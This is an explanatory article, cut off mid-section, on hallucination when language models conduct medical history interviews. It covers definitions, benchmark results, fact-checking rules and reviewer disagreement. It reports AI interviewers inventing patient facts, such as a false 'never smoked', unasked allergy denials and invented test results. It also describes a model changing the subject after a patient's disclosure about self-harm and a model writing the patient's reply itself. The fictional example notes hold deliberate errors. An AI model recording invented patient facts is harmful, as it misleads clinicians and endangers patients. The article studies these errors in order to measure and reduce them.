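# Hallucination in medical interviews led by language models, and whether asking more questions reduces it

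## What a medical interview by a language model is, and what hallucination means in it

A medical interview led by a language model is a conversation in which software generates the questions that a doctor or nurse would otherwise ask a patient about their health. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text; ChatGPT runs on one. As *interviewer*, the model produces each new question from what the patient has said so far. Afterwards it usually writes the *note*, a summary for the clinician who takes over. The *transcript* is the full record of the conversation.

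A busy clinician may read the note without opening the transcript, and so not notice if the note contains something the patient never said. Augnito Research warned in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) that a made-up allergy or illness can spread through the medical record and lead to dangerous treatment. Asking more questions could reduce such errors, since the interviewer has no need to invent a fact the patient has already given. But each further answer could also be misreported, so the approach needs testing.

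### What the history is for

Doctors call the patient's account the *history*, and drawing it out *history taking*. The history covers the present complaint, past illness, medicines, allergies, illness in the family, and habits such as smoking. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, gives a common checklist for the complaint: when it began, where it is, how long it has lasted, what it feels like, what makes it better or worse, whether it spreads, whether it changes with the time of day, and how bad it is on a scale of 1 to 10. The answers narrow down the possible diseases and help doctors choose examinations and tests.

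How often a doctor can make a diagnosis from the history alone depends on the patients. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) cites several earlier studies. Hampton and colleagues (1975) attributed 82.5% of diagnoses in 80 patients to the history, Sandler (1979) found it decisive in 56% of diagnoses among 630 patients, and Peterson and colleagues (1992) put its share at 76% in an American outpatient unit. Hampton's figure, the highest of the three, includes what the doctors learned from the referral letter. The history seems to be less informative for chest symptoms. Leuppi and colleagues, cited in *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients*, followed 243 patients with such symptoms and found the diagnosis correct after the history in 41%.

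Language models also rely on the patient's history. In *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* (2024), Fukuzawa, Yanagita and colleagues gave ChatGPT 30 fairly simple written cases. It named the right diagnosis in 23 cases from the history alone, and in 28 when examination findings and test results were added. Several of the misses involved histories with little detail. The appendicitis case did not mention moving pain, a typical symptom, and ChatGPT answered gastroenteritis. The meningitis case recorded only headache and fever, and five attempts produced no single diagnosis. In all 30 cases, someone else had already collected the history.

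### A chest-pain interview in six exchanges

In this fictional interview, a 58-year-old man opens a clinic's intake app, which already has his age and sex from the booking form. The interviewer asks what is wrong, and he says he has had a tight feeling in his chest, on and off, since Monday. It then asks where the feeling is and whether it spreads. He says it is in the middle of his chest and sometimes goes down his left arm. The interviewer asks what sets it off, and he says that climbing stairs does and that it fades after a few minutes' rest. When asked about other symptoms, he reports a little breathlessness but no sweating or nausea. The interviewer then asks about other illnesses and regular medicines. He says he takes amlodipine for high blood pressure, and adds that he takes ibuprofen most days for a bad knee. The sixth question is about smoking, and he says he quit six years ago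 after smoking twenty cigarettes a day for most of his adult life.

The interviewer then writes a note in the usual four-part format, called SOAP. The *subjective* part contains what the patient reports. The *objective* part contains what somebody measured or observed, such as blood pressure, examination findings and test results. In an example from StatPearls, a patient's "stomach pain" is subjective, while tenderness that a doctor finds by pressing is objective. The *assessment* gives the likely diagnoses and the reasoning behind them, and the *plan* lists the next steps.

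| Part | What the interviewer wrote |
|---|---|
| Subjective | Man, 58. Central chest tightness on and off since Monday, at times spreading to the left arm. Comes on with stairs, eases with rest. Mild breathlessness, no sweating or nausea. High blood pressure, takes amlodipine. Never smoked. No known drug allergies. |
| Objective | No examination or measurements. |
| Assessment | Possible angina (pain from poor blood supply to the heart muscle). |
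| Plan | Same-day review by a clinician. Electrocardiogram. |

Most of it is sound, but "never smoked" is a *contradicted fact*, because the patient described decades of smoking. "No known drug allergies" is an *unsupported fact*, because nothing in the transcript or the supplied records backs it. The interviewer never asked about allergies, and the booking form doesn't mention them. The line is unsupported even though the man may well have no allergies. It also does harm that a blank would not, because it suggests that somebody has already asked about allergies, whereas a blank might prompt the clinician to ask.

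The missing ibuprofen is an *omission*. The patient mentioned it, but the note leaves it out, even though regular ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack. The term also covers relevant facts that the interviewer never asked about, such as heart disease in close relatives. An omission is not a hallucination, because it adds no false statement to the note.

The man never mentioned angina, but a clinician would reasonably infer "possible angina" from tightness that comes with effort and goes with rest. Evaluators need detailed rules to separate such inferences from inventions, and they do not all classify them the same way.

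Two more terms describe the questioning rather than the note. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant facts that the interview brought out. Suppose a cardiologist lists twelve relevant facts about this man, and the six exchanges produced nine of them (onset, place, spread, trigger, relief, other symptoms, past illness, medicines, smoking) but missed allergies, family history and severity. Coverage is then 75%. The ibuprofen counts as covered even though it is missing from the note. *Premature closure* means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. An interviewer that stopped after the third exchange and wrote "angina" would have closed prematurely, even if angina turned out to be right. It would have no information about the man's blood pressure, medicines or smoking, but the form of the note would still have a place for each.

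### What counts as a hallucination

In research on text generation, hallucination means output that reads fluently but lacks support in the source. *Beyond Literal Summarization* describes two types, a distinction that comes from work on automatic summaries. *Intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, and *extrinsic* hallucination adds something the source does not contain. In the chest-pain note, "never smoked" is an intrinsic hallucination and "no known drug allergies" is an extrinsic one.

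Medical researchers often define hallucination more broadly. One such definition covers any output that is wrong, illogical or unsupported by sound clinical evidence, if the error could change a clinical decision. Its proponents also ran an international survey in late 2024. Of 70 respondents, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients. The proponents describe the respondents as clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, and participants mentioned literature reviews more often than patient diagnosis as the place where errors appeared (38 mentions against 15). The survey is good evidence that people who use these models at work are familiar with the problem, but it doesn't measure how often hallucinations occur in medical interviews.

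The broad definition also covers two kinds of error that need different checks. If the interviewer tells the man with chest pain that ibuprofen protects the heart, it makes a false claim about medicine, which a reviewer can check in a pharmacology textbook. "Never smoked" is a false claim about this patient, so the reviewer has to check the transcript. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots on the web, makes a similar distinction between *factuality* errors, where the content is false, outdated or impossible to verify, and *faithfulness* errors, where the output departs from what the user supplied. But its overall definition also includes incomplete answers, so the missing ibuprofen would count as a hallucination. Reviewers also treat omissions this way in practice. One physician, checking a model's timeline of a hospital case, marked the absence of an earlier stomach operation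 as "unsupported".

Some recent evaluations focus more on invented facts about the patient. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) instructs a *model judge* (a language model that grades another model's output) to check an AI dental coach for invented history, symptoms, measurements and medicines, and not to treat general clinical knowledge as automatically a hallucination. The list also includes invented procedures and terminology, which are errors about medicine. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, has a much narrower category for severe cases. It covers only definite statements about details such as dates, numbers, test results or medicines that have no earlier support from the patient's side.

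In an interview, errors about the patient are more dangerous than errors about medicine because they are harder to catch. A clinician can often recognize bad pharmacology from training alone, but has no independent knowledge of whether a stranger smoked. From here on, hallucination therefore means an unsupported or contradicted claim about the patient that the interviewer makes, in its questions or in the note.

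### Why an interview differs from an exam question

Language models first drew attention in medicine by answering licensing-exam questions. Such a question presents a *vignette*, a paragraph with the patient's history, examination findings and test results already selected, and often includes a short list of possible answers. The interviewer in the chest-pain example started with only a booking form and a report of a tight feeling, and had to ask for everything else.

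*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) measured how much this difference lowers performance. Its test, CRAFT-MD, turned 2,000 vignettes into conversations with a *simulated patient*, a person or language model that plays a patient from a written case. Here the patient was a model that answered in everyday language. The model under test asked questions until it offered a diagnosis, another model graded the answer, and doctors checked a sample. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, scored as follows.

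| What GPT-4 had to work from | Correct, four answers to choose from | Correct, no answers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its own interview | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Its own interview, rewritten as one paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |

Asking questions helped GPT-4 but did not recover everything in the vignette. When the interviews were rewritten as exam questions, using only what the simulated patient had revealed, GPT-4 regained about 4 of the 19 lost points with answer choices. Most of the remaining loss probably came from facts the patient never revealed. Dermatologists who read a sample of conversations about skin disease judged that GPT-4 had collected a complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations. They could name a single most likely diagnosis from what it had gathered in only 53%.

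CRAFT-MD scored diagnoses, so its figures are not hallucination rates. The doctors did check whether the simulated patient invented facts, and found its answers almost perfectly accurate on questions that the vignette covered. On other questions, it sometimes said that it had no information and sometimes denied the symptom. Such a denial can put an unsupported fact into the transcript even if the interviewer invents nothing. The patient instructions in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) guard against this. The simulated patient may use only the supplied facts, opens with at most two of them, and must say that it does not know when asked about anything else.

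Only part of the lost accuracy is due to poor questioning. Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, repeated the test with GPT-4o on neurosurgery questions. Without answer choices, accuracy fell from 78.4% on vignettes to 30.3% in conversation with a simulated patient alone. It rose to 61.8% when the researchers added a second source that GPT-4o could ask for scans, laboratory results and examination findings. Much of the missing information was therefore something no patient could have supplied. On a small set of cases in the same conversational setting, neurosurgery residents got 70.0% right, compared with 28.3% for GPT-4o, and needed fewer turns.

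Results for models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o are mixed. *KlinikeBench* (2026) compared diagnosis from a full intake summary with diagnosis by conversation across 333 tasks. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 percentage points better in conversation, while DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% with the summary to 29.4% in conversation. Conversation therefore no longer makes models worse as a general rule, though the comparison also changed how the information was presented. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), every model did worse in conversation, by 13 to 39 points. The models stayed on topic, but their coverage ranged from 10% to 37%, and they stopped early in at least 45% of dialogues even though they had up to 20 turns.

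*Hx2Dx* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of questioning from that of reasoning. Its researchers took the interviews conducted by the best questioner they tested, GLM 5.3 Flash, and gave them to other models as if those models had conducted them. Accuracy rose each time, and GPT Luna 6 went from 47.4% to 56.3%. But GPT Luna 6 reached 83.9% with the full written case, and the researchers concluded that even the best interviewer had not collected all the evidence. Some of this 27.6-point gap may come from the dialogue format, as the rewritten interviews in CRAFT-MD suggest, but the gap is much larger than any gain GPT-4 made from rewriting.

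## How to decide whether a recorded fact is supported

To count the hallucinations in an interview, a reviewer compares each statement about the patient with what the patient had said up to that point. The reviewer may be a clinician or a model judge, and both follow the same steps.

1. Split the output into single facts. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) defines a single fact as one indivisible assertion with a subject, a predicate and an object. How finely reviewers split affects the rate. An example in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) turns one sentence about a dense patch in the lower left lung into five facts, so one wrong word there is either one error in one sentence or one error in five facts. Some facts also lose their meaning alone. "It fades with rest" needs the chest tightness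 beside it, and annotators for *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for medical fact-checking, group such facts with their context.
2. Keep the facts about the patient. Medical explanations, diagnostic reasoning and advice drop out. A question stays in if it asserts something. "Has the cough changed since your fever on Monday?" asserts both a fever and a day.
3. Look for backing in earlier turns. A question can rest only on what the patient said before it, since a "yes" afterwards may just mean that the patient went along with the suggestion. For the note, reviewers can use the whole transcript and any supplied records. If the patient corrected an earlier answer, the correction counts.
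4. Compare the level of detail. "A few beers at the weekend" backs "drinks alcohol" but not "six units a week". The judge's instructions in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) single out negations, quantities, units, dates and qualifiers as details to watch.
5. Label the fact supported, unsupported or contradicted. The same instructions require an exact quotation from the evidence for every supported fact, which lets a second reviewer check the label quickly.
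6. Grade the severity separately. A wrong allergy and a wrong start date can carry the same label but differ greatly in danger. The CREOLA framework, for example, separates major from minor errors. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, built a checker for notes of doctor–patient conversations that rejects any note with even one critical hallucination, however accurate the rest is.

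### TeleMedBench's rule for severe fabrication

*TeleMedBench* applies a detailed version of these steps to what the interviewer tells the patient. Of its 996 cases, the 579 in the public set come from case reports in two medical journals and from teaching cases written for actors who play patients. The other 417 are real Chinese online consultations with identifying details removed. Gemini-3.8-Flash simulates every patient, answering from a script and raising its own questions, worries and corrections. The model under test interviews the patient, can open documents and order tests, and writes a note at the end. *TeleMedBench* compares 36 configurations from 12 model families on the public set, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately.

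For the fabrication check, a turn is one message from the interviewer plus the patient's reply. Only earlier turns count as evidence, so the reply to a question can't support an assertion made in that question. An assertion is supported if the patient has already stated the same fact at the same level of detail, or if an image the patient has sent contains it. Equivalent wording is fine, so "2-3 weeks" backs "two or three weeks". An assertion is a severe fabrication only if it meets all six of these conditions:

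- The interviewer states it definitely, as an existing fact about the patient, and not as a guess, explanation, diagnosis or recommendation.
- It gives a time, a frequency or count, a number, a test result or details of a medicine.
- Nothing from the patient's side in earlier turns supports it.
- It is not a rewording, an equivalent summary or an approximation of the right size.
- It is not an attempt to interpret an image.
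- It does not come from extending a time across parallel clauses, presumably as when a patient reports a cough and a sore throat for three days and the interviewer gives each symptom three days.

GPT-5 searched for fabrications, and Gemini-3.1-Pro had to confirm the severe ones. For 35 of the 36 configurations, the share of consultations without a severe fabrication rounds to 100%, so fewer than one in 200 contained one. The exception was MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, at 99%. The researchers also rescored four models' consultations three times to give more precise figures. The table shows these figures alongside results from a separate check of whether the model's orders, referrals and note conflicted with the conversation or contained something invented. It also includes the two models that did worst on that check.

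| Model | Consultations with a severe fabrication in the dialogue | Consultations with a conflict or invention in the orders, referrals or note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (max) | under 0.5% | 20% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | about 1% | 35% |

Current models rarely invent a date, a dose or a test result while talking to a simulated patient. But the low rates are weak evidence about other kinds of invention, because the rule covers only times, numbers, test results and details of medicines. "Never smoked" and "no known drug allergies", the two hallucinations in the chest-pain note, would probably both pass if the interviewer said them aloud. The rates in the second column are higher, even though the judge for that check is instructed not to report doubtful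 cases. That column also includes errors that are not about the patient's history, such as an order that conflicts with the advice given, so comparing the two columns doesn't directly show how much more models invent in writing than in conversation.

### When inference counts as support

Augnito Research argues in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that strict matching wrongly counts ordinary medical writing as hallucination. Doctors translate everyday language into medical terms and draw conclusions from patterns of symptoms, so much of a good note isn't a word-for-word record of the conversation. To measure the effect, the company had a language model write notes for 100 anonymized doctor–patient transcripts and graded them with two versions of a model judge. The strict version counted a claim as a hallucination unless someone had explicitly stated it. The inference-aware version also accepted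 paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and any conclusion that a trained clinician would reasonably draw.

The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under the strict judge and 9.1% under the inference-aware one. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Strict judge | Inference-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | Penicillin allergy, with rash | Supported | Supported |
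| Paraphrase | "Nausea without emesis", for nausea but no vomiting | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Drug name | Lisinopril, where the patient said Zestril, a brand of it | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Inference | Reflux disease, from burning that rises into the chest and pain at night | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Standard phrase | "Alert, in no acute distress" | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Overreach | Family history of colorectal cancer | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
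| Contradiction | Allergy to sulfonamides, where the patient reported only penicillin | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The argument is clearly right about emesis and lisinopril, because a judge that rejects those is testing vocabulary. But sound medical inference may not explain the whole 26-point drop. The inference-aware judge also had access to a medical knowledge base and could look for support in every part of the consultation, so more than the definition changed. Similar average rates also don't show that the judge and the human annotators flagged the same claims.

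The company's sample note is a better test. The patient said the pain "sometimes" wakes him, but in the note it "frequently" wakes him. He smoked for about fifteen years and gave no daily amount, but the note records 15 pack-years. It also gives his age as 54, which is not in the transcript but may come from the chart the doctor evidently had open. The company's claim-by-claim comparison leaves out all three details. Its two examples of real hallucination, the colorectal cancer and the sulfonamide allergy, do not appear in the printed note. The inference-aware judge also accepted "alert, in no acute distress" on the grounds that the patient's vital signs were normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The example therefore shows that the judge accepts good paraphrases, but not that it catches small inventions in a fluent note.

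### Which inferences are safe to record as facts

A recorded fact contains a guess if it could be false even when everything the patient said is true. The judge in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* applies much the same standard, accepting a statement only if the source fully entails it.

A recorded fact usually counts as supported if it only translates the patient's words into medical language. For example, "dyspnea on exertion" is supported if the patient reported getting breathless climbing stairs, because that is what the term means. Equivalent drug names also count, but recognizing them requires outside knowledge, which the instructions in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* forbid. A strict rulebook should therefore make an explicit exception for them.

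The recorded figure of 15 pack-years is not supported. One pack-year is twenty cigarettes a day for a year, so smoking five a day for fifteen years comes to less than four pack-years. The difference matters because doctors use pack-years to decide who should be screened for lung cancer.

A diagnosis is also unsupported if the patient only described a symptom in lay terms and the note records the diagnosis as history. Burning in the chest after meals may be reflux, but it may also come from the heart. If the assessment says "possible reflux disease", the clinician can judge it as reasoning, but "reflux disease" in the list of past illnesses implies that a doctor has already diagnosed it. In the consultations recorded in Augnito's transcripts, a doctor asked the questions and could correct a wrong conclusion in the note from memory. When a language model conducts the interview, the clinician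 who reads the note was not there, so a generous rule about what counts as supported is riskier.

Recording "about a year" as "12 months" is a milder case. *TeleMedBench* would accept it as an approximation, while a judge that checks for qualifiers might flag the missing "about". The change rarely matters unless a treatment or diagnosis depends on a cut-off near 12 months. The interviewer can avoid the problem by writing "about 12 months".

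Writing "denies fever" when nobody mentioned fever is more serious, because it implies that somebody asked, as "no known drug allergies" does in the chest-pain note. *TeleMedBench* is inconsistent about this. Its instructions forbid the interviewer from treating an unmentioned symptom as absent, but its check of the note accepts "denied (not reported by patient)" for items that never came up. Fatehi and colleagues also exclude *pertinent negatives* (recorded absences of symptoms that bear on the diagnosis) from their main accuracy score, treating them as a convention of note-writing. They argue that a score which pools every unsupported claim overstates the clinical risk. That is probably true for many negatives, but a clinician may act on "no chest pain" or "no drug allergies".

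When a doctor's own note says a patient doesn't have a symptom, it may reflect something the doctor saw or asked while the recording was off. An interview by a language model has no unrecorded part, so a denial is unsupported if the model never asked the question. A short entry such as "fever not asked about" would be accurate. In a sample consultation from *TeleMedBench*, Claude-Opus-5.5 handled this well by writing that it had not obtained the patient's alcohol use and leaving the allergy field empty.

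Statements about examinations need the same care. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded consultation into a note. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. The description may well match what the patient said, but a later reader will take it as something a clinician saw.

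### How much reviewers disagree

Annotators can label inconsistently even when the rules are clear. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied how people mark factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers labelled 541 answers section by section. Where several people had labelled the same section, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 85% of the time, but mostly because both saw no error.

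Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed. According to their labels, an individual annotator had found only about a fifth of the errors. GPT-5, used as a model judge, found far more but missed some that people had caught. Two medical experts who checked the same section disagreed in 19% of cases, and two fact-checkers disagreed in 33%.

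These figures probably overstate the difficulty of checking patient facts, because the final reviewers saw mostly contested sections and were judging medical claims, which may require research. A reviewer can search the transcript to see whether a patient mentioned smoking. Still, checking patient facts also involves reading a long, mostly correct text for a few small errors, and people are likely to miss some. That weakens the comparison in *Beyond Literal Summarization* too. If its human annotators missed errors, the 10.4% figure is too low, and a judge that matches it is too lenient.

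Some disagreement about whether a fact is supported comes from the standard applied, not from carelessness. Fox and colleagues gave the same 1,295 suspected errors to the same model reviewer under two instructions. When the reviewer had to reject every suspected error it could defensibly refute, it upheld 9.3%. Under a more lenient instruction, it upheld 79.0%. The share of sampled notes with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. The main audit used the demanding standard. A physician who checked a sample of its decisions confirmed 20 of the 21 errors it had upheld, but also judged all nine suspected errors it had rejected to be real. The errors upheld under the demanding standard were therefore trustworthy, but the count was incomplete.

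Fox and colleagues conclude that no standard is the correct one and that a rate is hard to interpret without the instructions used to produce it. This is sound advice for comparing published rates. In an interview led by a language model, however, there is good reason to judge the history strictly and the assessment more leniently, because clinicians expect to question a diagnosis but tend to accept the history as given. At least two reviewers should label each fact independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The share of disputed facts should also be published, since it shows how far the rate depends on judgement.

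### Eight facts under two rules

In another fictional interview, a 61-year-old woman describes a cough. The table lists eight facts from the resulting note. The strict rule requires every meaningful detail to appear in her words or a clear paraphrase. The tolerant rule combines the instructions for Augnito's inference-aware judge with *TeleMedBench*'s allowance for symptoms that nobody mentioned.

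| Fact in the note | What the transcript contains | Strict rule | Tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough is worse at night | "It's worst at night" | Supported | Supported |
| Cough has lasted 12 months | "About a year" | Unsupported | Supported |
| Breathless on exertion | She gets out of breath on the stairs | Supported | Supported |
| Has reflux disease | Burning behind the breastbone after big meals | Unsupported | Supported |
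| Denies fever | Nobody mentioned fever | Unsupported | Supported |
| Ramipril dose is 5 mg | She takes ramipril but doesn't know the dose | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| No drug allergies | Penicillin once gave her a rash | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Former smoker | She gave up twenty years ago | Supported | Supported |

Five of the eight facts count as hallucinations under the strict rule (62.5%), and two under the tolerant rule (25%). A reviewer who accepts the rounded duration but rejects the diagnosis and the denial would count four (50%).

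The missing allergy is the most dangerous error, since a clinician who trusts the note might prescribe penicillin. But under the strict rule it adds as much to the rate as the rounded duration does, so an interviewer that fixed only the duration would appear to improve as much as one that fixed only the allergy.

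## How unsupported facts arise while the model is asking questions

An unsupported fact can enter the record in six ways before the interviewer starts writing the note. One fictional interview can illustrate them all. A 47-year-old woman opens an intake app and writes that she has had dizzy spells for two weeks.

### Filling a gap without asking

A woman with dizziness tells a language model interviewer that she had a blood test last month. The model replies that her mild anemia could explain the dizziness, then asks about her sleep, although she had not given a test result or been asked for one. Language models produce likely text, and in medical writing a finding often follows the mention of a test, so the model may add a finding that the patient never reported.

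Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a very similar error when they tested how well models judge the urgency of a health problem. A 29-year-old man wrote that he felt fine and had had routine blood tests. Mistral 7B, a small open model, told him that his "elevated INR" might point to a problem with his liver or his medicines. INR measures how slowly blood clots, and the man had given no value for it.

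The benchmark has 78 written cases. Half give only symptoms, and the other half also include examination findings and test results. Each model had to choose a level of urgency and explain its choice. A model judge then checked the explanations for clinical details that were not in the patient's message. It found such details in 69.2% of the explanations from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, and in 45% to 67% of those from four small open models.

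These rates probably overstate the problem. The researchers deliberately made the judge strict, so it also flagged reasonable inferences and warnings about how symptoms might develop. One of their two printed examples is also doubtful. Mistral 7B suggested postpartum depression to the distressed father of a six-week-old baby. The researchers label this biologically impossible, but doctors recognize depression in new fathers.

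The judge flagged 48.7% of ChatGPT Health's explanations as unfaithful when the model saw only symptoms, and 89.7% when it also saw examination findings and test results. The researchers think that the models elaborated on the extra data. However, the judge may have compared the explanations only with the patient's own words, in which case it would have flagged accurate references to the test results. When the researchers limited explanations to two or three sentences, the flagged share for Gemma 2 9B fell from 56.4% to 25.6%.

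The models in that benchmark had to answer at once, but Siddharth Vohra, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, tested models that could ask for missing information. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that he asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about medical images without including the images. In about 82% of roughly 11,700 responses, the models declined because there was no image. In the other 18%, they invented a diagnosis, which varied with the patient's age, sex and race. When asked about a chest X-ray, for example, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for roughly 77% of young Black patients. Models therefore tend to fill a gap with whatever they associate with that kind of patient, which makes the invention plausible and hard to spot.

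Interviews leave many gaps that a model can fill with unsupported facts. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 adults who had been in intensive care. Twelve models interviewed them, asking one question at a time for at most 15 turns, and then wrote a summary, a diagnosis and a list of medicines. GPT-5 acted as judge and deducted points for failures on a fixed list. Depending on the model, between 62% and 95% of consultations omitted the patient's past medical history. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score but still omitted it in 93% of its consultations.

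The models had instructions to write "Not available" for anything they had not learned. The judge's list includes three kinds of failure to do so:

- A *major fabrication* is false or unsupported information in the summary that could mislead diagnosis or treatment. It costs 1.5 points out of 5.
- A *minor fabrication* is an error of interpretation that would not materially affect a clinical decision. It costs half a point.
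- An *incorrect assumption* is an unsupported fact that the model treats as confirmed when it explains its diagnosis. It also costs half a point.

Niu and colleagues do not give separate rates for the two kinds of fabrication and for omissions. They combine all three in a single score for the summary, on which GPT-5.5 lost an average of 0.79 points and Qwen3-235B lost 1.81. Those losses could come mostly from omissions.

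*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a small study that counted gaps filled with unsupported facts. It compared ten interviews by GPT-4o with six by psychiatrists and psychologists, using the same two simulated patients. Each patient had ten facts to discover, such as a family history of mental illness, employment and use of alcohol or tobacco. After each interview, GPT-4o completed a form from the transcript and could answer "unclear or not addressed". The clinicians also completed the form for their own interviews.

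When an interview had never raised a topic, the form still contained a definite answer 57% of the time for GPT-4o's interviews (21 of 37) and 28% for the clinicians' (5 of 18). All these answers were negative, and about 95% of GPT-4o's were correct. A family history of mental illness is fairly common, and nobody inferred that a patient had none, so the guesses seem to have been based on how common each characteristic is. Such guesses will usually be right, but they are wrong for patients whose history is unusual. These are the errors that more questions are most likely to prevent.

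### A question that assumes its answer

The interviewer next asks the woman how long after standing up the dizziness starts, and she answers that it takes a few seconds. She has not said that standing up causes it, and it actually happens when she turns over in bed. But her reply seems to confirm that standing is the cause, so the note will read "dizzy on standing". Dizziness on standing suggests a drop in blood pressure, whereas dizziness on turning over suggests an inner ear problem.

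A reviewer who checks only the note may miss this error by taking "a few seconds" as confirmation. The interviewer could have avoided it by asking the patient what she is doing when the dizziness starts.

Models seem to ask more questions that put the interviewer's wording into the record when the patient agrees, even if the question itself assumes nothing. In the psychiatric study, 77% of GPT-4o's questions opened in a yes-or-no form, such as "Have you" or "Do you", compared with 34% of the clinicians'. GPT-4o often added an alternative. For example, it asked a patient whether they had ever spoken to a doctor about their anxiety or were seeking support for the first time. Shi and colleagues reasonably counted this as an invitation to say more, but a bare "yes" would be impossible to interpret, and neither option fits someone who has seen a counselor but not a doctor.

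How often an assumption in a question becomes a recorded fact is much less certain. Niu and colleagues' judge deducted a quarter of a point for each "suggestive" question, one that biases the patient's answer. They do not publish the number of suggestive questions, but GPT-5.5, the best model, lost an average of only about 0.01 points for the quality of its questions. The judge can therefore have found a suggestive question in at most a few percent of its consultations. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, lost 0.57 points, though a large part of that was for repeated questions.

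The limit applies only to what the judge noticed. The question about standing up sounds like ordinary history taking, so a judge might let it pass, as the patient did. *TeleMedBench* does not settle this either, because its rule for severe fabrications does not cover an assumption about what sets off the dizziness.

### A vague reply that becomes definite

When the interviewer asks a woman about heart trouble, she says that she doesn't think so, but they did a scan once. The interviewer moves on to her family, and "no heart disease" goes into the record. Her reply supports only the weaker claim that she knows of no heart disease. Somebody must have had a reason to order the scan, and a follow-up question about it might have changed the answer.

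Models rarely follow up when a patient gives an uncertain answer. Niu and colleagues' judge recorded a failure when a patient said "don't know" or "not sure" and the interviewer did not clarify the point within three turns. The failure rate was between 90% and 99% for all twelve models. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-235B did best, at about 90%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst.

The figure appears to count consultations with at least one such failure, so a single neglected "not sure" among fifteen replies would be enough for a consultation to count. It does not mean that models ignored nine in ten uncertain replies. Some follow-up questions would also have been pointless, because a simulated patient may say it doesn't know when the hospital record has no answer, whereas a real patient might remember after a prompt or check the medicine box. A neglected reply becomes a hallucination only when the interviewer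 treats it as definite, and the failure rate does not measure how often that happens.

The judge has had only a limited check. Twenty medical experts rated its assessments of 120 consultations, and the median rating was at least 4.2 out of 5 for every model and every part of the assessment. But the experts rated how well the judge's assessments matched their own clinical judgement instead of labelling the consultations independently, and people tend to agree with a reasonable assessment they have already seen.

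In the psychiatric study, GPT-4o asked a simulated patient about thoughts of self-harm and got a vague reply. The patient answered "I don't know...not really", added that they got tired of everything sometimes, and said they were not going to do anything. GPT-4o then asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similar reply from the same simulated patient spent six turns on it, asking about hopelessness, passive thoughts of death and, finally, means of self-harm. In six of GPT-4o's ten interviews, the patient disclosed something about safety and the model changed the subject without acknowledging it.

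In that study, 22% of the form fields remained unclear after GPT-4o's interviews and 50% after the clinicians'. Shi and colleagues conclude that the clinicians more often declined to judge when they lacked clear information, while the model was more likely to commit to an answer. The gap also arose because GPT-4o brought out 88% of the facts that were true of the patient, and the clinicians only 39%, so there was less for GPT-4o to leave unclear. For its main comparison, the study used GPT-4o to fill in the forms from both sets of transcripts. The difference may therefore reflect what the interviews covered more than the clinicians' caution. The 50% is also very imprecise (±26 points) because it comes from only six interviews.

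Vague replies may do little harm to the diagnosis. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested five models on 85 cases, each with a simulated patient who behaved in 17 different ways. Neither vague nor incoherent patients significantly reduced any model's diagnostic accuracy. However, the incoherent patients talked a great deal, and the models got slightly more of the relevant facts from them than from cooperative patients. The result may not hold for someone who is vague and says little. A correct diagnosis also does not show that the record is correct, since a note that identifies the inner-ear problem could still contain a false "no heart disease".

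### The model writes the patient's reply

The model asks the woman what medicines she takes. Before she can reply, it writes an answer for her, saying she takes only paracetamol now and then, and moves on to the next question.

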